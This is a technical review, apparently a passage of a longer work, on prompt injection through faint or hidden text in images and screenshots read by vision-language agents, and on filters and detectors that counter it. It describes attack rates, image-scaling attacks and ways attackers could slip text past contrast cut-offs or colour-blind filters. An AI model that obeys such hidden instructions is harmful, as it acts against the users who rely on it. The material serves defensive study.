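Li and colleagues examined why tests in running apps gave lower rates than static tests. In the cases they examined for agents that use screenshots, the agent did not recognise the altered content 63.8% of the time, and in another 18.8% it recognised the content but still chose a legitimate button. These cases exclude tasks where both tests agreed.

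More reasoning made one agent, AutoDroid, easier to misdirect. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, its misdirection rate in running apps rose from 43.3% with minimal reasoning to 79.1% with the most, on tasks the apps supported. AutoDroid reads no pixels, so this is evidence about misleading text in general, not about faint text in images.

Lee and colleagues found the same tendency in models that do read pixels. Reasoning raised attack success in 42 of 48 comparisons, though the text was nearly opaque (95%). *VLMs Read Aloud* suggests this may happen because reasoning models copy text from the image into their reasoning, where it is easier to use. But when the researchers replaced that reasoning with a wrong answer from the same passage, the two models adopted that answer only 23% and 37% of the time, compared with 90% and 94% for the right answer. In those tests the image contained evidence against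 the wrong answer, whereas often nothing in an image contradicts a faint instruction about how to reply.

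## Faint content that a model should still read

People rely on models to read faint text, and they may need this most when they can hardly see the text themselves. Deleting faint text before the model receives it is the simplest way to keep the model from acting on faint instructions, but it would also prevent this use.

### Paper, screens and scans

Most tills print receipts on thermal paper, which darkens where the printer heats it. The print fades with light, warmth and time, but an assistant that fills in expense claims still needs to read the total when it has turned pale grey. In old letters and registers, the ink gets lighter while the paper gets darker, which reduces the contrast. Pencil notes on a form are often paler than the print around them, and a scanner set up for black ink can make them paler still.

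Other content is faint on purpose. A "DRAFT" watermark is pale so that people can read the text on top of it, and a model that misses it may treat an unfinished contract as final. On screens, paleness often has a meaning. A greyed-out button is unavailable for now, and grey text in an empty box is an example or a suggestion, not something the user typed. A model has to both read these words and notice that they are faint.

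Xu and Wang (2026), in *Practice in Text, Act in Pixels*, describe a model that transcribed text correctly but misinterpreted its appearance. They used the open model Qwen3-VL-4B to turn screenshots of simulated phone apps into lists of elements for an agent. In one app, the search box showed a restaurant chain's name as a suggestion. The model transcribed the name correctly but listed it as ordinary black text, not as the placeholder in an empty field. The list would not show an agent that it could type there.

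A filter that removes faint text by erasing small differences in brightness would also erase faint findings in medical images. Radiologists usually view brain CT scans by spreading a narrow range of densities, about 80 Hounsfield units (the density scale for CT), over the whole grey scale. In an 8-bit image, each unit then covers about three grey levels. In the first hours after a stroke, the affected tissue may be only a few units below healthy tissue, which makes it roughly 10 levels darker. The faint text that Li and colleagues showed to 195 people differed from its background by a similar amount, 12 levels.

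People with low vision often ask a model for help because text is too faint for them to read. Tang and Shin (2026), in *Hawkeye*, put the number of people with visual impairments at 253 million and propose smart glasses that could read signs, medicine bottles and nutrition labels for them. Black text at 3% opacity on white is too faint for someone with a Pelli-Robson score of 1.0, even in large letters. A model that read only what its user could see would be little help to this person and would read nothing to a blind user.

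### Counts from web pages and apps

Faint text is easier to count in software than on paper, because a program can read the colours from the code. Every year, the accessibility organisation WebAIM runs an automated check on the home pages of a million popular websites. In 2026, 83.9% of these pages had text below the minimum contrast in the web-accessibility guidelines, with an average of 34 instances per page (Wissiak, *Unpacking the WebAIM Million report*). In 2025, the figures were 79.1% and 29.6 instances (WebAIM, 2025). The average page in 2025 had 1,257 elements, so about 2.4% of elements had low-contrast text, although many of the others contained no text.

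Most text that fails the contrast guidelines is still easy to see, since even a medium grey on white fails them. *Colour Contrast on the Web* (Vaughan and Ortiz Suarez, 2026) took colours from the code of 240 home pages and found 4,327 different pairs of text and background colour. Of these, 40.9% had a contrast ratio below 4.5:1, but many fell only slightly short.

Some of the colour pairs look exactly like hidden text. Vaughan and Ortiz Suarez list ten of the lowest-scoring sites, and seven of them, including those of the University of Adelaide, the government of Alberta and the US Air Force, had a pair of identical or almost identical colours (1.0:1). These sites are probably not hiding anything. When the code gave a text colour but no background, the researchers assumed a white background, so a white heading over a dark photograph would count as white on white. A defence could make the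 same mistake and delete a visible heading if it judged text by the colours in a page's code instead of by the pixels.

Xu and Wang's audit of app screens comes closer to counting text that people might miss. Their agent learned from a list of the visible elements on each screen, so they had to check that the list contained nothing invisible. A program hid each element in turn and compared the screenshots before and after. On 240 screens with 10,571 elements, hiding 79 of them (0.75%) changed the screenshot only faintly, and all 79 were low-contrast text. Hiding another 10 changed nothing. After fixing how their software named certain icons, they checked 240 screens again and found 200 elements (1.81%) that changed the screenshot only faintly when hidden. They do not say whether all 200 were text.

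One rate is more than twice the other, and the fix to the icon names doesn't obviously explain why. Both come from simulated Chinese-language apps, so other software may have quite different rates. They also leave out the faintest text, because before the audit the software dropped anything below 5% opacity and any text with a contrast below 1.08 against a plain background. If this is the web-accessibility ratio, the contrast threshold removes all text at grey level 247 or above on white, including black text at 3% opacity.

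### How well models handle faint and illegible content

Agents can cope with many changes to a page's appearance, but there is little direct evidence about faint text. In *RealGUINoise*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents on websites and phone apps with 42 kinds of everyday interference, one of which changed a web page's text to a low-contrast colour. Visual interference as a whole reduced task success by 16.0% relative to undisturbed tasks, the smallest drop of the four categories of interference. Blurring the page and removing its colour had almost no effect.

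The 16.0% covers the whole visual category, which includes cookie banners, autoplaying videos and small fonts, not just faint text. Some agents also receive text from the page's code, so they can read it whatever its colour. An agent counted as successful if it completed the task in at least one of three attempts, which hides occasional misreadings.

A model may also fail to notice that something has become faint. In *DiffSpot*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 13 VLMs two screenshots of the same web page and asked them to list any differences. In 300 pairs, the researchers had lowered the opacity of one element. The best model, Kimi K2.5, spotted 58.3% of these changes, which is fairly good for this test, since no model found more than 40.7% of changes overall. Across 13 kinds of change, the average number of altered pixels was almost unrelated to how often models noticed the change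 (a correlation of −0.08). An agent that compares screenshots after each action may therefore miss that a button has turned grey, even if the change covers many pixels. The test did not measure whether models could still read the fainter element, and it had no human comparison.

Tang and Shin trained Hawkeye, a pair of models, to read text that is hard to make out. They asked volunteers to film text up close and then walk backwards for about eight seconds. Software transcribed the sharp first frame, and that transcript served as the correct answer for the later frames, where the text was smaller and blurrier. The median text height fell from 28.0 pixels in the first frame to 10.9 in the last.

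The researchers trained two Qwen3-VL models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, first on the correct transcripts and then with reinforcement learning, which rewarded transcripts for having the right words in any order and penalised extra words. On frames with text at most 20 pixels tall, the smaller model scored 14.2 points higher than its original version on a 100-point scale, and the larger one scored 9.9 points higher.

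Tang and Shin also measured how small text can be before models start to misread it. In the videos, accuracy fell once text was less than about 20 pixels tall. On clean computer-generated eye charts, most models stayed accurate down to about 5 pixels. At 4 pixels, the smaller Hawkeye model got 48% of characters right and GPT-6 Astra got 27%. The gap between 20 and 5 pixels suggests that blur, video compression and viewing angle matter as much as size.

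The gains may not come entirely from training, because Hawkeye received images enlarged to three times their size and the original models did not. Enlarging alone can help, so a fair comparison would enlarge the images for both.

Such training may also make hidden text easier for models to read, though this is untested. On frames with small text, Hawkeye's attention moved from large print towards fine print that the original models tended to skip. Its training also rewarded it for every correct word, even if a person could not have read that word in the frame. Late frames kept the first frame's transcript, so some of those words may no longer have been visible at all.

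Unlike blurred text in a video, faint text in a screenshot has sharp edges. Several models can already read a phrase at 2% opacity, so there may be little room for improvement except on small print or busy backgrounds. A model that reads faint text better would also not necessarily be more likely to follow instructions written in it. Researchers could give Hawkeye and the original models the same enlarged images at decreasing contrast, using random codes to test reading and harmless instructions to test obedience.

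### The two errors of a cut-off

Suppose a defence deletes all text with a contrast below some cut-off *t*. It can make two errors:

deletion rate = share of legitimate text with contrast below *t*

miss rate = share of hidden text with contrast of *t* or more

Raising the cut-off lowers the miss rate but raises the deletion rate. Both can be zero only if all the hidden text is fainter than all the legitimate text.

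Otherwise, the overlap in contrast between the two kinds of text limits how accurate the rule can be. Each kind can be plotted as a curve that shows how common each contrast is, with an area of 1 under the curve. At any given contrast, the rule has to get one kind wrong, and it does best when that is the kind with the lower curve. The two error rates therefore add up to at least the area where the curves overlap.

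For two bell curves of the same width, with the cut-off halfway between their centres, each error rate is 2.3% if the centres are four standard deviations apart and 16% if they are two apart. If the curves coincide, the two rates add up to 100% wherever the cut-off is, so the rule is no better than deleting text at random.

The real curves could look quite different, because Xu and Wang count faint elements without giving the contrast of each one, and researchers chose the contrasts in attack studies rather than sampling them from what attackers use.

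Error rates also don't account for how rare hidden text is. The table illustrates this with invented rates of malicious text and the two shares of faint elements from the app audit. It assumes that all the faint elements in the audit are legitimate and that all malicious elements are faint.

| Malicious elements | Legitimate elements deleted per malicious one, if 0.75% are faint | If 1.81% are faint |
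|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 750 | 1,810 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 75 | 181 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.5 | 18 |

If one element in 100,000 is malicious, there are about 750 faint legitimate elements for every attack. Deleting everything faint stops the attack but also removes those 750 elements. Deletion is still worthwhile if the average malicious element does more than about 750 times as much harm as losing the average faint legitimate one. This is possible because losing a pale timestamp does little harm, whereas a stolen password can do a great deal. The rate of attacks will also vary a lot, and may be far higher in emails from strangers than in a phone's settings menu.

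The figure of 750 applies only to a rule that deletes everything the audit counted as faint. A rule with a cut-off of 1.08 would probably delete none of the 79 low-contrast elements, because the software had already dropped text below that value. For the same reason, it is unknown how much other text the rule would delete.

The harm from deletions also depends heavily on which elements disappear. In another experiment, Xu and Wang trained a screen reader on lists from which they had randomly removed a quarter of the elements. It made errors on 12.3% of elements, compared with 25.6% for the untrained reader. But the agent that relied on it completed only 22.1% of its tasks, compared with 43.0% with the untrained reader. The trained reader missed 22.5% of the elements that the agent needed, while the untrained one missed 6.4%. The experiment shows that missing elements can seriously harm an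 agent's performance even when the overall rate of missing elements is low, but it doesn't show how often agents need faint elements, because the deletions were unrelated to contrast.

### Whether contrast alone can separate the two

The case against relying on contrast alone can be set out in five steps:

1. A rule based only on contrast treats any two pieces of text with the same contrast in the same way.
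2. Some legitimate text has the same contrast as some hidden text.
3. At that contrast, the rule must therefore either delete the legitimate text or keep the hidden text.
4. Attackers can choose the contrast of their text, but faded receipts and greyed-out buttons stay as they are.
5. Attackers can therefore place their text just above any cut-off, and raising the cut-off to catch it deletes more legitimate text.

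The first step is true by definition, and the third follows from the first two. The second is hard to deny, because a fading receipt passes through every contrast between black and blank, including whichever one an attacker picks. How serious the overlap is depends on how often it occurs, which is still an open question.

The last two steps are true, but they leave out that text above the cut-off is more visible, so users are more likely to notice it. A cut-off can therefore be useful even if attackers adapt to it, as long as people look at the right part of the screen.

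Defenders of a cut-off can accept all five steps and still argue for placing it at the limit of human vision. They can argue that if a reference viewer with good eyesight cannot see some text, nobody can have meant it for a human reader. Deleting everything below that limit should then remove no legitimate text. The two kinds of text would overlap only above the limit, where users can at least see what the model reads.

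This argument works well for screenshots, because designers choose colours by looking at them and would notice if a label had disappeared. Xu and Wang's software applied a cut-off of this kind, and when one of them compared 15 screens with their lists, nothing that counted as visible was missing. The argument also works for users with low vision, provided the reference viewer has good eyesight, because the model would then read them everything a sighted person could see.

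The argument is much weaker for paper, because it assumes that the author saw what the model receives. A receipt is printed in clear black, and its total still counts after the print has faded. A page may be readable on the table but not in a photo taken in a dark room. Some printed text is meant to be invisible at first. Many cheques have a background pattern that hides the word "VOID" until someone photocopies them, and a bank would want a model to read that word.

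Even for screenshots, a contrast cut-off at the limit of vision mainly prevents wrongful deletions and can still miss a lot of hidden text. The text in Li and colleagues' study would have a contrast ratio of about 1.11 on a white background, so a cut-off of 1.08 would not remove it, even though more than a third of the questionnaire's respondents never saw it.

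## What contrast normalisation and filtering can and cannot remove

The most obvious remedy for hidden text is to process each image before the model receives it. An operation can remove faint text only if it discards information. If someone could work out the original pixel values from the processed image, the text is still there, and a model may be able to read it.

### Rescaling contrast

Fixed standardisation, the (x − mean) / spread step described earlier, loses no information, because multiplying by the spread and adding the mean restores the original values. *MEME-Fusion@CHiPSAL 2026* (2026), a study of hate detection in Nepali memes, describes a CLIP pipeline with a mean of 0.485 and a spread of 0.229 for the red channel. OpenCLIP lists a spread of about 0.27. Dividing by 0.229 instead of 0.27 makes every difference in red values about 18% larger, for faint and black text alike, so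 the mismatch would not hide any text.

Some software measures the mean and spread of each image instead, which can make faint text much stronger. On a plain page where text covers a share *p* of the pixels, the spread equals the difference between text and background times √(p(1 − p)). After division by the spread, the difference is therefore

1 / √(p(1 − p))

and the original contrast has dropped out. If text covers 5% of the page, the result is 4.6, whether the letters were black or at level 247 on white. If black print covers another 5% of the page, the spread becomes much larger and the faint letters end up only 0.14 from their background.

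Stretching is the simplest form of contrast normalisation. The software finds the lowest and highest levels in a region and spreads them over the full range:

output = 255 × (x − low) / (high − low)

If a region contains only levels 250 to 255, stretching them linearly to the full range of 0 to 255 multiplies every difference by 51. Text at level 254 on white moves to 204, and its Weber contrast rises from 0.9% to about 40%, making it easy to see. A single black pixel in the region would prevent this increase, because the levels would already span the full range. Many programs therefore ignore the most extreme pixels or work on small regions.

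Stretching also multiplies any noise in the image by 51. The ratio of the text's contrast to the noise stays the same, so an ideal observer gains nothing. People gain a great deal because the noise in their eyes is added after the stretch. A model might gain if its encoder responds weakly to small differences, but it could do worse if such harsh images were rare in its training data.

Histogram equalisation spreads out the levels that many pixels share. If F(x) is the share of pixels at level x or below, and F(low) is the share at the lowest level, then

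output = 255 × (F(x) − F(low)) / (1 − F(low))

Histogram equalisation can make faint text on a mostly white page almost as dark as ordinary print. Suppose a page is 4% black print (level 0), 1% faint text at level 247 and 95% white (level 255). Equalisation leaves the black and white unchanged but moves the faint text to 255 × 0.01 / 0.96, or about level 3. In a photograph that already uses all levels about equally, equalisation changes almost nothing.

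Contrast-limited adaptive histogram equalisation (CLAHE) equalises the histogram separately in small tiles and limits how much it amplifies contrast. It cuts the tallest bars of each tile's histogram down to a set limit, spreads the excess evenly over all brightness levels, and blends the results of neighbouring tiles. With the limit at four times the average bar height, a one-level difference on a white tile grows to about 5 levels and an eight-level difference to about 12.

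Zhang and colleagues propose contrast enhancement as a defence for phone agents, arguing that it would make hidden text either visible or washed out. They did not test it, and they call the protection partial. Enhancement reveals text only to someone who looks at the enhanced image, but the user of a phone agent sees the unenhanced screen. It can help a human reviewer or a program that searches for hidden text, but it may also make the text easier for the model to read.

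Contrast enhancement removes faint text only if it also clips, setting every pixel beyond some level to pure white or black. Suppose software stretches levels 20 to 240 over the full range of 0 to 255. Levels 247 and 255 both become 255, so text at level 247 on a white background disappears. But for text at level 120 on a grey background of 128, the difference grows from eight levels to about nine.

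Two studies measured how contrast enhancement affects reading, though neither used faint text on a plain background. In *Whispering to a Blackbox*, Samandarov, Ismoiljonov and colleagues (2026) damaged images of text with blur, noise and compression, then applied 16 standard filters. They measured the character error rate of EasyOCR, a text-recognition program, which is the number of corrections needed per character of the correct text. The best filter, CLAHE, lowered the rate from 0.772 to 0.714, so the output was still mostly wrong.

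A preprocessor trained on EasyOCR's errors did better, lowering the rate by about 8 points. It could change each pixel by up to a tenth of the full range, or about 25 levels. Samandarov and colleagues argue that filters designed to look good to people ignore what the recogniser is sensitive to. A reviewer therefore can't tell from how an enhanced image looks whether a model will read it better or worse.

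In the other study, by Peng and colleagues on text hidden in large light and dark shapes, CLAHE hardly changed Qwen3.5-9B's score, probably because it left the interfering fine detail in place.

### Rounding and dead zones

Rounding to coarser levels does discard information. With steps of 16, the rule is

output = 16 × floor(x / 16)

where "floor" means rounding down to a whole number. Levels 135 and 129 both become 128, so text at 129 on a background of 135 vanishes. But 128 stays at 128 while 127 becomes 112, so a difference of one level grows to 16. Rounding can therefore turn text that nobody could see into text that many people could.

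When levels are rounded down to multiples of 16, text survives only if it and its background round to different values. If the background level is random, a difference of *d* levels survives with a probability of d/16, for *d* up to 16. A 12-level difference therefore survives three-quarters of the time, and when it does, it grows to 16 levels. Faint text is easier to remove from a white background because all levels from 240 to 255 become 240. The 12-level text that Li and colleagues showed to people would disappear on pure white, but on an off-white background of 250 it would come out 16 levels darker than the page.

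Noise makes rounding even less dependable. In a clean image, text at level 130 and a background at 136 both round to 128. If a scanner adds noise with a standard deviation of 8 levels, about 38% of the text pixels fall below 128, compared with 14% of the background pixels. After rounding, the letters remain as areas with more dark dots.

Coarse rounding can also help a model read. When Peng and colleagues reduced their images to three levels, Qwen3.5-9B's score rose from 26.4 to 37.2 out of 100, probably because the rounding flattened the texture around the hidden letters.

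A dead zone avoids the accidents of rounding because it depends on the size of a difference, wherever it falls on the scale. It estimates the local background *b* and applies a cut-off *T*:

output = b if |x − b| < T, otherwise x

A filter with a cut-off of 10 levels erases text at 247 on a background of 255 by changing it to 255, but leaves text at 243 unchanged. It never increases a one-level difference between text and background.

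The background is difficult to estimate. Software might use the median level in a window of 21 by 21 pixels around each pixel. This works for small print, where most of the window is paper. In a large heading with strokes 30 pixels wide, a window centred on a stroke contains mostly text, so the software uses the text's own level as the background. The difference is then zero, and the heading passes through unchanged. A larger window would detect the heading, but would also treat shadows and gradual shading as differences from the background.

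A single cut-off also can't match human vision, because people need more contrast to read small letters than large ones. On the desktop monitor described earlier, most people with good eyesight could make out a 40-pixel heading at level 247 on white, but a cut-off of 10 would delete it. It would also keep 12-pixel print at level 243, which few of them could read.

A filter that matched human vision more closely would split the image into layers from coarse to fine and give each layer its own cut-off, based on the contrast sensitivity function. The cut-offs would also have to rise on busy backgrounds, where texture masks faint letters. On a white background, the cut-off for coarse layers would be about one intensity level, so this filter would remove almost no large text.

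### Blur and JPEG compression

Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. In a Gaussian blur, the weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ pixels. A striped pattern with *f* cycles per pixel keeps this share of its contrast:

share kept = exp(−2π²σ²f²)

The table applies the formula to smooth stripes at a blur of 2.5 pixels. Each cycle is one dark and one light stripe, so stripes 5 pixels wide have a frequency of 0.1 cycles per pixel.

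| Stripe width | Contrast kept | Black stripes (255 levels) | Faint stripes (8 levels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 pixels | 0.04% | 0.1 levels | 0.004 levels |
| 5 pixels | 29% | 74 levels | 2.3 levels |
| 10 pixels | 73% | 187 levels | 5.9 levels |
| 25 pixels | 95% | 243 levels | 7.6 levels |

The strokes of ordinary body text are only one or two pixels wide, so this blur would erase black print that everyone can read. A faint heading with strokes 25 pixels wide would remain almost unchanged. The share of contrast that survives depends only on stroke width, so blur removes faint text only when the text is also small.

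JPEG compression has a similar effect. It divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern, using larger steps for fine patterns than for coarse ones. At quality 75 in the most widely used JPEG software, the step for a block's average brightness is exactly one level, so a large letter one level darker than the page can survive.

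Fine lines are more fragile under JPEG compression. If a block contains vertical lines one pixel wide that alternate between white and four levels darker, JPEG rounds the strength of every wave pattern that describes the lines to zero, and the block becomes an even grey two levels below white. If the darker lines are eight levels below white, they survive. JPEG removes small letters that differ from the background only in colour more easily, because it usually stores colour at half the resolution and rounds it in larger steps.

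Li and colleagues suggest downsampling, compression or blur as defences for phone agents. In their logs, a small model, Gemma 4 E4B, often ignored faint text in the status bar, and they think stronger downsampling or compression may have blurred it away. They did not test any of these filters, and they warn that aggressive processing may stop agents from doing their normal tasks. Gemma 4 E4B is also a poor model to copy, because the agent that relied on it to read screenshots failed at almost everything even without interference.

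### Defences tested on optimised noise

Some researchers have tested image filters as defences against prompt injection, but with a different kind of hidden signal. In *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) hid noise rather than words in the image, optimising it pixel by pixel to make a model answer a different question from the one the user asked.

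Without a defence, the noise succeeded in every trial on everyday photographs with MiniGPT4-llama2, the model it was optimised on. JPEG compression at quality 75 cut the success rate to 12.8%, and rotating the image by a random angle of up to 15 degrees cut it to 22.6%. The most effective defence made five copies of the image, set a random 20% of the pixels in each to black, and took a majority vote over the answers. It reduced the success rate to zero on these photographs and to 5.5% on photographs containing text.

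These results don't apply to faint text. Optimised noise depends on a precise combination of many pixel values, so small changes across the image can break it. Text can survive the same changes because readers recognise words by the shapes of their letters. A page rotated by a few degrees is still easy to read, and JPEG compression preserves large faint letters.

The effect of blacking out random pixels is harder to predict. Four-fifths of each stroke would be unchanged, so a model that ignored the black dots would lose little. But the dots differ from the page by up to 255 levels, and among them a model might miss text that differs from the page by only eight levels while still reading black print. Testing this would require running the same model on both faint text and ordinary print.

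### Resizing

Shrinking an image, much like blurring it, removes thin faint strokes and keeps wide ones. Shrinking can also reveal text that is not visible at full size. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) reported images that looked harmless at full size but showed instructions once the system had shrunk them for the model. The security company found the problem in several products, including Gemini's web interface and Google Assistant on an Android phone. In Vertex AI Studio, another affected product, the user still saw the full-size image while the model received the smaller one.

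Shrinking an image can produce a pattern that people don't see at full size. This can happen when the original contains detail finer than the spacing between the samples that make up the smaller image.

A filter that runs before the last resizing step can miss text that appears only after resizing. An application could avoid this by shrinking the image below the model provider's size limit and then filtering the result. Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, or at least showing users the image that the model receives. A preview would reveal text that becomes clear when the image shrinks, but not text that is still too faint to see.

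Resizing also affects text in large, soft shapes. As İncidelen and colleagues found, shrinking can erase sharp outlines and let models read the shaded letters underneath. Peng and colleagues shrank images from a content moderation system to 40 by 40 pixels, with results that varied between models:

| Model | Score on original images | Score after shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.5 | 68.6 |
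| Qwen3-VL-235B | 24.4 | 66.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.2 | 44.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.3 | 11.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.3 | 6.3 |

Shrinking also reduces the number of visual tokens, so Peng and colleagues separated the two effects as far as they could. Qwen3.5-9B scored 29.2 when limited to 64 visual tokens per image. A stronger blur with the same number of tokens raised the score to 67.0. At the normal number of tokens, removing medium-sized detail while keeping coarse and fine detail lowered the score from 26.4 to 11.2. A filter could therefore hide this kind of text from a model, but it would probably also damage ordinary text of about the same size.

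### Differences in colour

A filter that measures only brightness does not remove text that differs from its background only in colour. Suppose the background is mid-grey, with red, green and blue all at 128, and the text has levels of 128, 123 and 155. The text is 27 levels bluer, but its Y value, the usual approximation of luminance, is 128.1, compared with 128.0 for the background. A dead zone that works on Y alone would therefore pass the blue letters to the model unchanged. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, most models could read text with much smaller colour shifts.

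Converting the whole image to greyscale would remove these letters, because 128.1 rounds to 128. It would also remove legitimate content, such as a red warning on an equally bright green background. This loss may matter little for some tasks, since removing a page's colour hardly affected the agents in the RealGUINoise tests.

A dead zone for colour images needs separate cut-offs for lightness and for the two colour directions. The colour cut-offs could be higher for small text, but not much higher for large letters and blocks, because people notice slight tints in them.

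### Filters modelled on human vision

If a filter gave a model only what the human visual system passes on, the model might stop reading text that people can't see. The best evidence for this approach comes from Wolff and colleagues, who blurred images before image classifiers received them. They used a benchmark of distorted pictures that people had seen for a fifth of a second and sorted into 16 kinds of object. They measured error consistency, which is how often a model and a person are both right or both wrong on the same picture, corrected for chance:

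κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A blur of 2.5 pixels raised the error consistency between one version of OpenCLIP and people from 0.28 to 0.37, compared with 0.43 between people. Accuracy fell from 78% to 72%, the human average. Filtering with the human contrast sensitivity function gave an error consistency of 0.365, about the same as the best blur.

The increase in κ corresponds to only a small increase in how often a person and a model agree. If the person is right 72% of the time and the model 78%, they would agree on about 62% of pictures by chance, and a κ of 0.28 means they agree on about 73%. If both are right 72% of the time, a κ of 0.37 means they agree on about 75%. These conversions are rough because the benchmark averages over many conditions. Wolff and colleagues argue that some loss of accuracy may be necessary, because a model that is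 right much more often than people can't make the same mistakes.

A blur's width in pixels is also hard to interpret without a viewing distance. The benchmark's pictures were 224 pixels wide and filled 3 degrees of the visual field, so 2.5 pixels was about 0.03 degrees. On a monitor with 38 pixels per degree, the matching blur would be about 1.3 pixels. Stripes 2 pixels wide would then keep about 14% of their contrast, leaving black print 35 levels darker than the page.

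Wolff and colleagues studied object recognition, so their results don't show how the filter affects reading. The filter also has no threshold, although it has the same shape as the contrast sensitivity function, which describes thresholds. It multiplies all patterns of a given size by the same factor, so faint text stays in the same proportion to black text of that size. To hide what people can't see, the software would have to follow the filter with a dead zone, which sets small values to zero, or add noise like the eye's.

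*Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (Piper, Oliveira and Marques, 2024) simulates the retina and the next stage of the visual pathway. Its front end first subtracts the local average brightness from the image and divides by it. It then compares a small central area with its surroundings, which reduces both very coarse and very fine patterns. In one of its four channels, it also divides the result by the local contrast.

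Piper and colleagues added this front end to two ordinary image classifiers and tested them on small photographs with 75 kinds of damage. Accuracy on damaged images was about 13% higher than without the front end. On clean images, the classifiers kept 99.3% and 97.0% of their original accuracy. Adding a simulation of the brain's first visual area raised the gain on damaged images to 18–21%, but lowered clean accuracy to about 96% of the original.

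These results also concern objects, and the last step could make the problem worse for faint text. Dividing by local contrast is a form of contrast normalisation, so on a blank page it would strengthen faint letters unless a constant in the divisor limited the effect. A real retina also adapts to contrast, but its noise hides the faintest patterns, so a model of the eye without that noise may preserve text that the eye would lose. Piper and colleagues mention adding noise in future work.

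### Losses in ordinary reading

No published study seems to have measured how one filter affects both hidden faint text and legitimate text in the same VLM. The closest results show that the loss of accuracy depends on the filter and the task. When Samandarov and colleagues turned each pixel black or white according to its surroundings, EasyOCR's error rate rose from 0.772 to between 0.857 and 0.893. Edge-preserving smoothing raised it only to between 0.785 and 0.790.

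Heavy shrinking is much more destructive, as it made the sharp outlines in İncidelen's images unreadable to models and people alike.

A system could give the model a filtered copy alongside the original, which would avoid losing detail but leave any faint text in place. The extra copy can also reduce accuracy on other tasks. When Peng and colleagues added a copy shrunk to an eighth of the width and height, Qwen3.5-9B's score on their moderation images rose from 26.5 to 59.0. Its score on document questions barely changed, from 95.9 to 95.4, but its score on a general reading test fell from 879 to 834 out of 1,000, and its accuracy on diagram questions fell from 86.7% to 52.4%. The model still had the original diagrams, so the second image must have interfered in some way.

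### The security argument for a dead zone

In the best case, the filter has a dead zone set at the limit of human vision. If it erases every difference that a reference viewer couldn't see, then any text the model can still read, including an attacker's, must be visible to that viewer. This is true regardless of the attack's wording or the model's sensitivity, so it would still hold for future models that read fainter text.

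Text that the reference viewer can't see may still reach the model unless several conditions hold. The filter must run on the image that the model finally receives and cover both colour and brightness. It must never enlarge a difference in either, which rules out simple rounding. Its cut-offs must account for letter size and background texture, and the user must see the same image at a similar size.

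Even a perfect filter guarantees only that someone with good eyesight could see any text that passes it if they looked in the right place. The 12-level text that Li and colleagues used might well pass a filter based on such a viewer, yet nobody in their study mentioned it before being told where to look.

With the guarantee, a security team could still find the text in saved screenshots, and a suspicious user could find it by looking closely. The guarantee offers much less protection while an agent is working, because the agent may act within seconds and the user may not be looking at the screen.

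A higher cut-off would help somewhat. A dead zone of 13 levels on a white background would remove the text that Li and colleagues used, along with black text at less than about 5% opacity. Few designers choose such pale text for labels, so screenshots might lose little useful content, though faded receipts and medical scans would lose more. Attackers could respond with text 14 levels darker than the page, which people might overlook just as often.

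Li and colleagues tested only one level of contrast, so it is unknown how much contrast text needs before people notice it unprompted. Researchers could find out by showing different groups the same screenshot, with text 12, 24, 48 or 96 levels darker than the background, and then asking what they saw. If most people noticed the text at 24 levels, a dead zone set there could protect users of ordinary apps with a modest loss of legitimate content. If many still missed it at 96 levels, a dead zone strong enough to protect them would also erase greyed-out buttons and placeholder text.

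## Detecting hidden text and training models not to obey it

Other defences let the model keep the original image. They look for hidden text in a copy of it, warn the model about the text, or reduce the text's effect on the answer. Some target text that people can't see, while others target all text in images or only text that gives instructions.

### Searching screenshots for instructions

*SnapGuard* targets instructions, whether people can see them or not. Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *SnapGuard*, designed it to check each screenshot before a web agent receives it, in four steps:

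1. It measures how much the strength of edges varies across the screenshot. Unusually low variation counts as suspicious.
2. It makes a copy in which it inverts every pixel brighter than level 240, so that white becomes black.
3. Tesseract, a free OCR program, reads both the original and the copy.
4. It searches the combined text for phrases that call for an action, such as clicking a link, entering a password or overriding the user's request.

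The inversion helps much more with some shades of faint text than with others. On a white page, letters at level 240 stay as they are while the page turns black, so a difference of 15 levels grows to 240. Letters at level 247 become level 8 on a background of 0, so the difference is still only eight levels. Black print mostly disappears into the black page, so it no longer competes with pale text. On a grey or dark background, the inversion changes nothing.

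Du and colleagues tested SnapGuard on 948 harmless images and 2,185 malicious ones from eight kinds of attack. It caught 66% of attacks on average, ranging from 13% to 82% by kind. It raised false alarms on 4% of harmless embedded images and 14% of harmless screenshots. Without the inverted copy, the detection rate fell to 57%. When asked to look for attacks, GPT-4o caught 55% of them with no false alarms, but it took 14.5 seconds per image, compared with 1.8 for SnapGuard.

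These rates are weak evidence about faint text, because most of the attacks used visible pop-ups, messages and posts, or altered pixels without adding text. Du and colleagues show one example of a concealed instruction, on a government form, but do not report detection rates at different contrast levels. They also did not test the detector against attackers who know how it works.

The false alarms would be a problem for an agent that takes many screenshots. If each harmless screenshot had an independent 14% chance of causing one, a task with 20 harmless screenshots would have a 95% chance of at least one false alarm. SnapGuard would also let through a faint line of text that only states a false date, because it doesn't call for an action.

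### Comparing what the model reads with what people can see

A mismatch test targets invisibility itself. A program reads the image twice, once as it is and once after a filter has removed everything that a reference viewer could not see. It then compares the results:

hidden text = text read from the original − text read from the filtered copy

The filter could be the same dead zone that a stricter defence would use to delete faint text. Mistakes do less harm here because the model still receives the original image. For example, the total on a faded receipt would be labelled as hard to see, but the model could still read it.

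No one seems to have built and measured this test for text that exists only in pixels. The closest tool, *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025), works on PDFs and web pages. It first looks for text stored in the file that resembles phrases such as "give a positive review". It then renders the smallest area containing that text, runs Tesseract OCR on it, and reports any stored words that are missing from the OCR result.

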